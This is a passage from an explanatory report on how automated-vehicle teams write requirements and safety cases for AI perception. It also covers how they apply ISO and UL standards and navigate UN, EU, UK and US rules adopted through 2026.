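Requirements were hard to write even before retraining made them obsolete, particularly when one company wrote them and another had to meet them. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, studied this in seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. Habibullah and colleagues used the same interviews in another paper, so the two papers count as one set of evidence.

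One interviewee said that customers usually sent very abstract requirements, such as to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". No detector can do that, so the interviewee broke the requirement down into feasible ones for each component. This is normal engineering, but it changes what the customer is promised. Unless the customer sees the new requirements, its lawyers may go on believing that the system will never miss a pedestrian.

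Even precise requirements could be impossible to meet. Some clients asked an annotation company for a particular accuracy and then sent recordings from which nobody could achieve it. Others could not define success. One interviewee asked whether a detector would be good enough if it found everything but half of its detections were false. The requirement for the child detector does not limit false detections, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every shadow would pass, and the car would repeatedly brake for no reason. The requirement should also limit needless hard stops per 100,000 km, and a designer who has watched passengers during such stops should help choose the limit.

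The labels were also inconsistent, because hundreds of annotators had interpreted one specification differently and given the same type of object different labels in different images. The interviewees worried more about this than about boxes that were a few pixels out. At a workshop with 25 people from the industry, five of whom had also been interviewed, participants voted consistency the most pressing problem with annotations. A team can test for it with little effort by having two annotators label the same 200 pedestrians and counting how often they disagree about who is under 1.40 m.

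Heyn and colleagues concluded that carmakers could not buy data the way they buy brakes, by sending out a specification and taking the lowest bid. One carmaker had chosen suppliers it could talk to rather than the cheapest ones, or even those that might have been the most accurate. It wanted both sides to be able to change the specification without renegotiating the contract, but this flexibility helps only if they write down what they changed.

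The 2025 interviews suggest that these problems persist, but the two studies are not fully independent. Researchers at the same two universities in Gothenburg carried out most of the work, and both studies drew heavily on the Swedish car industry.

### How developers receive ethics tools

A good method doesn't help if developers ignore it. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies, one of which made vehicles. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not take it into account.

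The interviews give a better picture than the second answer suggests. One interviewee avoided the word "ethics" because it is "the kind of word that everyone understands in their own way". When asked about transparency, unpredictable behaviour and responsibility for harm, people described things they did. The interviewee at the vehicle company mentioned validating models, installing backup systems and building a system that does less harm than people would in the same situation. The last of these is close to a positive risk balance, although the interviewee did not use that term. The companies lacked a systematic way to find issues that nobody had thought of, and the interviewees tended to think only of physical harm.

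In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) tried to provide a more practical tool, a free website that sorts existing methods by stage of development, from design to monitoring, and has a page for automated driving. In January 2024 they emailed a survey about it to 40 automated driving companies in the United States and received nine responses, seven of them complete.

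All nine respondents found the tool relatable. Three said they would adopt it and three said they would not. Respondents wanted precise instructions, worked examples and case studies, and they wanted the tool to separate critical steps from those that are nice to have. Several found the language too general.

We cannot tell from nine responses how the industry feels about ethics tools. Three out of six is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. People who answer a survey about ethics are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, so their answers are likely to be more favourable than the industry's as a whole. Failing to reply isn't evidence of hostility either, because companies ignore many surveys.

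The complaints are more useful than the praise, because if an interested software developer can't tell what to do next, the instructions are unclear, regardless of how many others would agree. The respondents also had good reason to be patient with the tool, and they still asked for examples. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a workshop in April 2025, found the same imbalance on a larger scale, with broad agreement on principles but persistent difficulty putting them into practice. A team that wants its engineers to use a checklist should therefore attach at least one finished requirement and its test.

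### When the experts want different behaviour

Better instructions do not help if the experts disagree about what the car should do. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. All 18 put safety first but described it in different ways. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons for a vehicle's behaviour, including traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom.

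They also showed the experts an everyday case. A passenger has to be at an important meeting in 20 minutes and will make it if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

The experts agreed less about the law than about safety. Across the interviews, four treated traffic law as a moral baseline, while others thought a car could depart from it for safety or fairness. One of the more flexible experts wanted cars to match the speed of traffic where keeping to the limit would add risk, but to obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them. This position is coherent, but a programmer would need a more precise statement of it than "be flexible about the law".

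Suryana and colleagues propose that the vehicle should prioritize safety and may depart from the letter of the law, within limits, with good justification. An engineer can make the safety part checkable. If the vehicle travels at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h, gaining the 30 m needed to pull out, pass and return takes 5.4 seconds. In that time the vehicle covers 60 m and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 m, so the vehicle has to see at least 135 m of clear road, plus a margin.

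That calculation doesn't settle whether the car may cross the line. A lawyer who considers the line binding will object even if the road is clear for a kilometre, and the team can't permit crossing where the law forbids it. The team can write "the car stays behind the cyclist", record that this delays the passenger, and ask the authorities for an exception if it thinks the rule is wrong. The requirement "the car overtakes when appropriate" would satisfy everyone, but it would leave the decision to whoever writes the planning software.

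The 13 categories are a useful list of reasons to check before a team writes such a rule, but they don't show which reasons matter most. Some rest on a single expert's remarks, and Suryana and colleagues inferred some reasons that the experts had not stated outright.

### Signs that a requirement only looks shared

A team would probably accept the requirement "The vehicle treats all pedestrians fairly" without objection. But it includes no measure of fairness, so the ethicist, the machine learning engineer and the safety engineer could all agree to it while expecting different tests. The exercise in which each member writes down an example of failure will reveal these differences.

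It is harder to notice when a requirement has no owner. It helps to ask who would have to act if the test failed tomorrow, and whether that person could delay the release. "The perception team" is not a sufficient answer because it doesn't identify a person. If the supplier and the carmaker each name the other, they need to change the contract before they change the software.

The date of a requirement's last review is the easiest sign to check. The team compares it with the dates of the latest retraining, sensor change and extension of the operational design domain. If any of these is more recent, or the requirement has no review date, the team knows at most that an earlier version of the car met the requirement.

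## Choosing a common framework: safety cases, standards and law

Even when every requirement has an owner and a recent review date, the team still has to show that the whole car is safe enough. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, which connects the requirements to evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that developers, regulators and auditors share the safety case but use it for different purposes. The disciplines inside a team can do the same. The newest international rules for automated vehicles are also built around the safety case.

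### Claim, argument, evidence and challenge

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the taxi gives way to people at marked crossings". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. A folder of test reports contains no argument, so a reader can't tell whether the team ran the right tests. A challenge, which specialists call a defeater, is a reason why the claim may be false even if every test result is correct.

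The following sketch for a Level 4 taxi uses invented numbers.

| Part | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 50 km/h, the taxi fails to give way in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters at marked crossings | Safety engineer; a lawyer checks it against the traffic rules |
| Context | One city, day and night, dry or wet; "encounter" includes people waiting at the kerb | Human factors expert defines who is waiting to cross |
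| Argument | The taxi gives way if it knows where the crossing is, notices the person in time and can stop before the line | Software engineer |
| Evidence on perception | Miss rates by day and night for tall people, short people and wheelchair users | Machine learning engineer; an ethicist helps choose the groups |
| Evidence on stopping | Track tests on wet roads; 30,000 supervised encounters in the city without a failure | Test engineer |
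| Evidence on understanding | A trial in which pedestrians, some of them blind, can tell that the taxi is waiting for them | Designer |
| Challenge | Only 600 of the 30,000 encounters happened on rainy nights | A reviewer from outside the project |

The same 3/*n* rule used for miles without a death gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for all 30,000 encounters, but only 1 in 200 for the 600 on rainy nights. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim for rainy nights. The team can collect 29,400 more encounters in those conditions, keep the taxi off the road on rainy nights, or make it approach crossings more slowly and test whether that is enough. The first option would take the test department more time, the second would reduce revenue, and the third would make passengers' trips slower, so the engineers shouldn't choose among them alone.

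The sketch lets each profession keep its own idea of trustworthiness. The designer can still focus on what pedestrians understand, and the machine learning engineer on miss rates, as long as each can point to the claim their work supports. If there is no claim about wheelchair users, the ethicist can see the omission before the car is built.

The context deserves as much attention as the claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language. The work started with a hazard analysis of nine common situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and the top claim was split into smaller ones until each could be supported with evidence. The stated context is a simulator in which pedestrians behave randomly. Real pedestrians watch the car and react to it,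 so a reader can see that the case does not carry over to a street.

Yu and colleagues also argue both that the system rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The crossing similarly needs a second claim, that the taxi does not stop unnecessarily. A taxi that stopped for everyone standing near a kerb would fully meet the claim in the table, but it would block the street at bus stops.

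### How a safety case fails

If a team writes its safety case after making the design decisions, it ends up searching for documents that support them. The method Yu and colleagues propose has this problem to a small degree. Analysts search the system's documentation for evidence to support each claim at the bottom of the structure, but the method has no separate step for finding evidence against the claim. Yu and colleagues do tell analysts to repair weaknesses in the argument, but this depends on someone being motivated to look for them.

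A safety case can also fail because nobody is free to challenge it. If the reviewer who noticed the rainy nights reports to the manager responsible for the launch date, the reviewer may well describe the 600 encounters as "limited evidence, to be extended after release", and everyone will sign. A challenge needs an answer by a set deadline. The person who raised it should either decide whether the answer is good enough or be able to appeal to someone who can stop the launch.

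The most dangerous gap in a safety case is a situation the argument doesn't consider. For example, a developer could plausibly argue that a car reduces the risk by pulling over after a collision, without considering that someone might be underneath it, as a woman was when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over. A reviewer could have found this flaw without any data by asking where the injured person is when the car starts to move, but only if the company had asked someone to look for such questions.

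Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases were developed for systems that engineers specified in advance and could then freeze, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and a supplier may change the model later. They wrote mainly about generative AI, and their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. A pedestrian detector is easier to assess because it has a narrower task and a known place of use, but a carmaker that buys one from a supplier still has to deal with updates. The structure of the safety case shows which work to repeat after an update. Retraining the detector invalidates the miss rates and the 30,000 encounters, but not the track tests of the brakes.

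### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice on what the UN describes as identical rules, because countries belong to two different agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Parties to that agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada do not belong to it, but they were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

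Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written by a law firm about the January draft, gives a detailed account of the content. Manufacturers have four main duties:

- They run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures that control safety from development until after the sale. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- They write a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
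- They support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulation is credible. Authorities can ask for more tests.
- They monitor the vehicles in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. The vehicle also stores data for this purpose, in standard formats that an outsider can retrieve.

The rules set few numerical requirements. In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it shifts much of the burden of judging safety to the authority that reads the case. A small approval authority will find it hard to challenge a manufacturer that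 knows far more about the system.

The draft also has the same difficulty as the German ordinance. Under one provision, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This sounds absolute, but the safety case only has to show that the remaining risk isn't unreasonable. A lawyer can reconcile the two by distinguishing collisions that the ADS causes from those it is only involved in, though an engineer will still want to know what happens after the ADS first causes one.

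Experts have not yet agreed on whom the car should protect. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether the ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the question. The draft already describes animal behaviour that the ADS must deal with, so the dispute is more about the definition than about whether the ADS must respond to animals at all.

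On 5 December 2026, the legal position is as follows.

| Text | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global technical regulation (1998 agreement) | Established by the vote of 24 June 2026 | Each country decides through its own procedure whether and how to adopt it |
| UN Regulation 185 (1958 agreement) | Still a draft; parties can object until 30 January 2027 | Once in force, an approval in one participating country counts in the others |
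| Guidance on interpreting both | Unfinished; possible adoption in March 2027 | Helps manufacturers and authorities read the rules in the same way |

The six-month objection period began on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) sent its notice. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the 62 parties object, and it would enter into force on the day of adoption. Blocking it would take 13 objections, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. A country isn't bound by the regulation if it objects or gives notice that it won't apply it yet. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected entry into force in "roughly one month", but this doesn't fit the official notice, so a team should not rely on that date.

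The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that some countries wanted to finish the guidance sooner, while others worried about the effect on their national consultations. Manufacturers may therefore have to apply binding rules for at least the first weeks without agreed guidance on how to interpret them.

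The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs and motor sport, welcomed the rules but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the real test will be experience on the road. He adds that a car may be able to drive itself without an ordinary driver knowing how to use it safely, and that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. This emphasis is unsurprising from clubs that represent drivers, but it is also right. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes appeared in service and came back after a correction, and no authority could have learned that from a document before release.

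### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU's AI Act affects automated vehicles indirectly, though many developers assume it applies to them as it does to other high-risk AI. In *Trustworthy AI on the Road*, Vellinga (2026) explains that the Act classes automated vehicles as high-risk but leaves products under the EU's type-approval and general vehicle safety regulations outside its direct scope. Instead, when lawmakers write new rules under vehicle law, they have to take into account the Act's requirements on data governance, records, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

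Vellinga finished the chapter in April 2024 and used the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act kept this route. In October 2025, Wijbenga and colleagues described the same link between the final Act and the two vehicle regulations. They also wrote that high-risk automotive systems "must comply" with the Act's requirements, which could mislead readers into thinking that a carmaker has to prove compliance with the Act itself. The carmaker has to comply with vehicle rules that lawmakers adopt "taking into account" those requirements, and that wording gives lawmakers plenty of discretion.

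In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal matters less to a vehicle team than to most developers of high-risk AI, because the team has to watch for new acts under vehicle law regardless of when the AI Act's requirements start. Data protection law, by contrast, already applies directly to the car's recordings.

### Britain and the United States

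The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the content of its safety standard to a statement of safety principles. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. The standard's central idea, a "competent and careful" driver, is still open to interpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed UN guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they work out and apply this level of driving. They could compare the car with a model of such a driver or start from the behaviour expected of one. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard by different measures, and the government may not set a numerical threshold for a long time.

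In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet tests how well an ADS drives. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy on 3 September 2026. In *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, Fischer (2026) stresses that the strategy creates no binding duties. The department promises minimum performance standards for ADS competence, but in September the regulator NHTSA was still preparing the first step, a notice inviting comments before it proposes a rule. NHTSA is also revising standards that assume a human driver, and in 2026 it granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals.

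Updated voluntary guidance is to cover remote operation, software updates and how vehicles deal with emergency crews, so cases where automated vehicles block fire engines will remain largely a matter for that guidance and local authorities, at least at first. NHTSA remains responsible for vehicle safety, and the states for licensing, registration and traffic law. A traffic violation can still concern both, since NHTSA may treat it as evidence of a defect.

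The United States voted for the UN text, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy it into federal law. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to present a convincing argument is neither. Congress has also considered a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require manufacturers to develop a safety case, according to BillTrack50's summary (2026). The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles. A House panel advanced it in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported.

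Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases to the regulator routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. The objection is serious because a case that stays in the company's files gets no outside challenge until something has gone wrong, and by then the authority will be reading it to assign blame. A separate transport bill with rules for automated trucks passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Trucking Dive noted that the draft of that bill would let the industry set the terms of its own safety case.

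### Which standard answers which question

Standards fill in some of what the law leaves open. The main ones mostly cover different issues, so teams rarely have to choose between them, though they often argue about which one to follow. Suppose the taxi fails to give way to a man in a wheelchair.

| Standard | Question it would raise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (functional safety) | Did a camera, computer or brake fail? | Weaknesses of a learned model that works as built |
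| ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) | Was everything working, but not well enough for this situation? | How to show that a model copes with people unlike those in its training data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles, 2024) | Did errors or weak outputs of the AI component create the danger? | Guidance for particular methods such as deep neural networks, and for software tools that use AI |
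| ISO/TS 5083 (safety of automated driving, 2025) | Did design, testing and monitoring after release fit together for this Level 3 or 4 system? | Detailed guidance on updating models and on data that change over time |
| UL 4600 (safety cases for automated vehicles) | Did the safety case consider wheelchair users at all, and did anyone independent check it? | How well the car has to drive |
| ISO 39003 (ethical considerations, 2023) | Did the designers think about whom the car's decisions put at risk? | Which decision is right |

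The gaps listed in the four rows from ISO 26262 to ISO/TS 5083 come from Wijbenga and colleagues' comparison. They are less serious than they look in a table, because ISO 21448 covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out, and a general standard with instructions for one type of neural network would be out of date within a few years. The missing guidance on updates is more serious, because every fleet receives updates.

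UL 4600 and ISO 39003 can both help the disciplines talk to each other, but in different ways. UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls for a safety case to consider, which a reviewer can use to look for weaknesses in the case. ISO 39003 brings ethical questions into the discussion but doesn't specify test results that an ethicist could ask for. A company could follow it faithfully, consider wheelchair users before building the car, and still build one that fails to detect them.

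### What binding rules cover well and thinly

Vellinga compared four themes of trustworthy AI with the law in 2024. The law gave good support to robustness and privacy, but not to transparency, particularly towards users, or to human oversight. The table extends the comparison to all seven EU requirements and takes account of the UN rules, though Regulation 185 is not yet binding.

| EU requirement | Coverage | Main rules | What a team has to add |
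|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Partial | UN rules on the user's role; German law on technical supervision | A way for every passenger to stop the car or get help |
| Technical robustness and safety | Good | Type-approval; UN Regulations 155 (cybersecurity) and 156 (software updates); UN rules of June 2026 | Pass marks, and tests of how an update changes a learned model |
| Privacy and data governance | Good in general | General Data Protection Regulation | Arrangements for bystanders, and for cars that several people share |
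| Transparency | Good for investigators, thin for everyone else | Stored driving data; guidance for users | Explanations after an incident for passengers and people outside |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Thin | No numerical limit on differences between groups in the UN rules | Separate limits for children, wheelchair users and others |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Thin beyond emissions | Emission limits | A view on jobs, travel habits and blocked streets |
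| Accountability | Partial | Audits, incident reports, product liability | A named person for each claim |

Safety and security score well partly because vehicle regulators have worked on them for decades. Fairness scores badly, although nobody opposes it. A rule that sets no numerical limit on how often a vehicle misses pedestrians can't limit how much that rate differs between tall and short pedestrians, so the gap in fairness follows from how regulators chose to handle safety. A good authority could still ask about the difference when it reads the safety case, but it has no duty to do so that the parent of a small child could cite.

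The rules on transparency have changed since Vellinga wrote. The UN rules now require guidance that helps users understand what an ADS can do, its limits and the precautions they need to take. Users get this guidance before the drive, so a passenger cannot learn from it why the car has just stopped, and an injured cyclist cannot learn from it that the software mistook a plastic bag for a child. Vellinga suggests that product liability may encourage manufacturers to inform users, since they can be liable for damage if they fail to. But fear of liability may also make a company's lawyers reluctant to explain a particular mistake.

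Human oversight is hard to apply to automated vehicles because they are meant to drive without a person watching them. Vellinga suggests that oversight during development might be enough, and cites the expert group's view that less human oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance. This is reasonable for a Level 4 taxi, but it would not be a good excuse for a Level 3 car that gives its backup driver a confusing request to take over.

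### Are there already enough frameworks?

Participants in the 2023 Swedish interviews thought there were already enough frameworks. Two and a half years later, Wijbenga and colleagues found gaps in nearly every area they examined. UN Regulations 155, 156 and 157 do not mention machine learning. Under Regulation 156, for example, a manufacturer must identify which systems an update could affect but does not have to analyse how the update might change a neural network's behaviour.

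Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the two groups were talking about different things. The interviewees meant ethical principles and general guidance, which are plentiful, while Wijbenga and colleagues were looking for rules that an approval authority could apply to a retrained model. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 were both published after the interviews, which suggests that engineers saw a need for more technical standards.

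The finding of gaps also calls for some caution, because AITHENA was a research project and its report recommends model cards and audit tools that the project itself developed. The report also describes vehicle AI as learning continuously on the road, which makes existing law look less adequate than it is. If a company freezes its models between releases, a regulator can assess each release, though this may take a lot of work. A regulation can also apply to AI without mentioning it. Regulation 155, for example, covers a cyberattack on a neural network just as it covers one on a door lock.

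A narrower gap remains after accounting for these points. Developers have plenty of lists of what to consider and several good accounts of how to organise the work, but they hardly agree on how good a learned component has to be, for whom, and how much of the proof must be repeated after an update. An eighth principle would not help with that. Better teaching, which the interviewees wanted, would help a little, since an engineer who knows the existing standards also knows what they don't cover.

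### How to choose and combine

A team should begin with the law of the places where the car will drive, because compliance is mandatory. For a taxi meant for one German and one Californian city, the team needs German approval of the vehicle and its operating area. In California, the manufacturer itself certifies the car, and the company needs state permits. Approval doesn't guarantee permission to drive. Wijbenga and colleagues warn of functions that are certified as safe but not legal in some EU countries. The lawyer therefore starts by listing the duties for each city with their dates, such as "probably from 30 January 2027" for UN Regulation 185.

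The team then writes one safety case for the car and attaches the duties each city imposes, because two separate cases would soon contain different accounts of the same braking system. Where the cities set different levels for the same duty, such as matching an average driver in one and a careful driver in the other, it's simplest to design for the stricter level. If the duties conflict, as when one city requires crash data to be stored for a long time and the other requires it to be deleted early, the team needs a separate solution for each city and should say so in the case.

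For each claim, the team asks whether a binding rule supplies a pass mark. The answer determines what to do next:

- If a rule has a pass mark, the team adopts it, and adds a stricter one of its own only if its agreed definition of "safe" demands it.
- If a rule exists without a pass mark, as with the "competent and careful" driver, the team sets the mark itself, writes down why, and shows it to the authority early.
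- If no rule exists, as with equal detection of wheelchair users, somebody with authority decides whether the company will make the claim anyway. Leaving it out is a decision as well and belongs in the record.

At this point, the team brings in standards, each for a particular question. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to almost every part of the taxi. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to components that have learned from data, and ISO/TS 5083 helps the team fit the parts together. The team can give UL 4600 to the reviewer and use ISO 39003 to prepare the discussion of who bears which risk. It keeps one list of hazards for all six standards, because people who have to maintain six lists are likely to stop updating most of them.

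The reviewer should start before the first important design decision, when changes are still easy to make. At the crossing, rainy nights missing from the test plan can easily be added during planning, but adding them after the tests takes another season. A large company can appoint a reviewer from a different department, while a small one may have to pay an outsider. The reviewer needs access to the raw results and the right to delay the launch without the consent of the person who wants to launch.

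Finally, the team can test whether the framework works for all its members, not just the engineers who wrote it. Each member spends half an hour with the safety case and tries to find the claim that covers their main worry, the evidence for it, and one result that would prove it false. For example, a designer may find that the safety case covers braking in detail but not what a blind pedestrian hears at the crossing. The team then writes that missing claim next.
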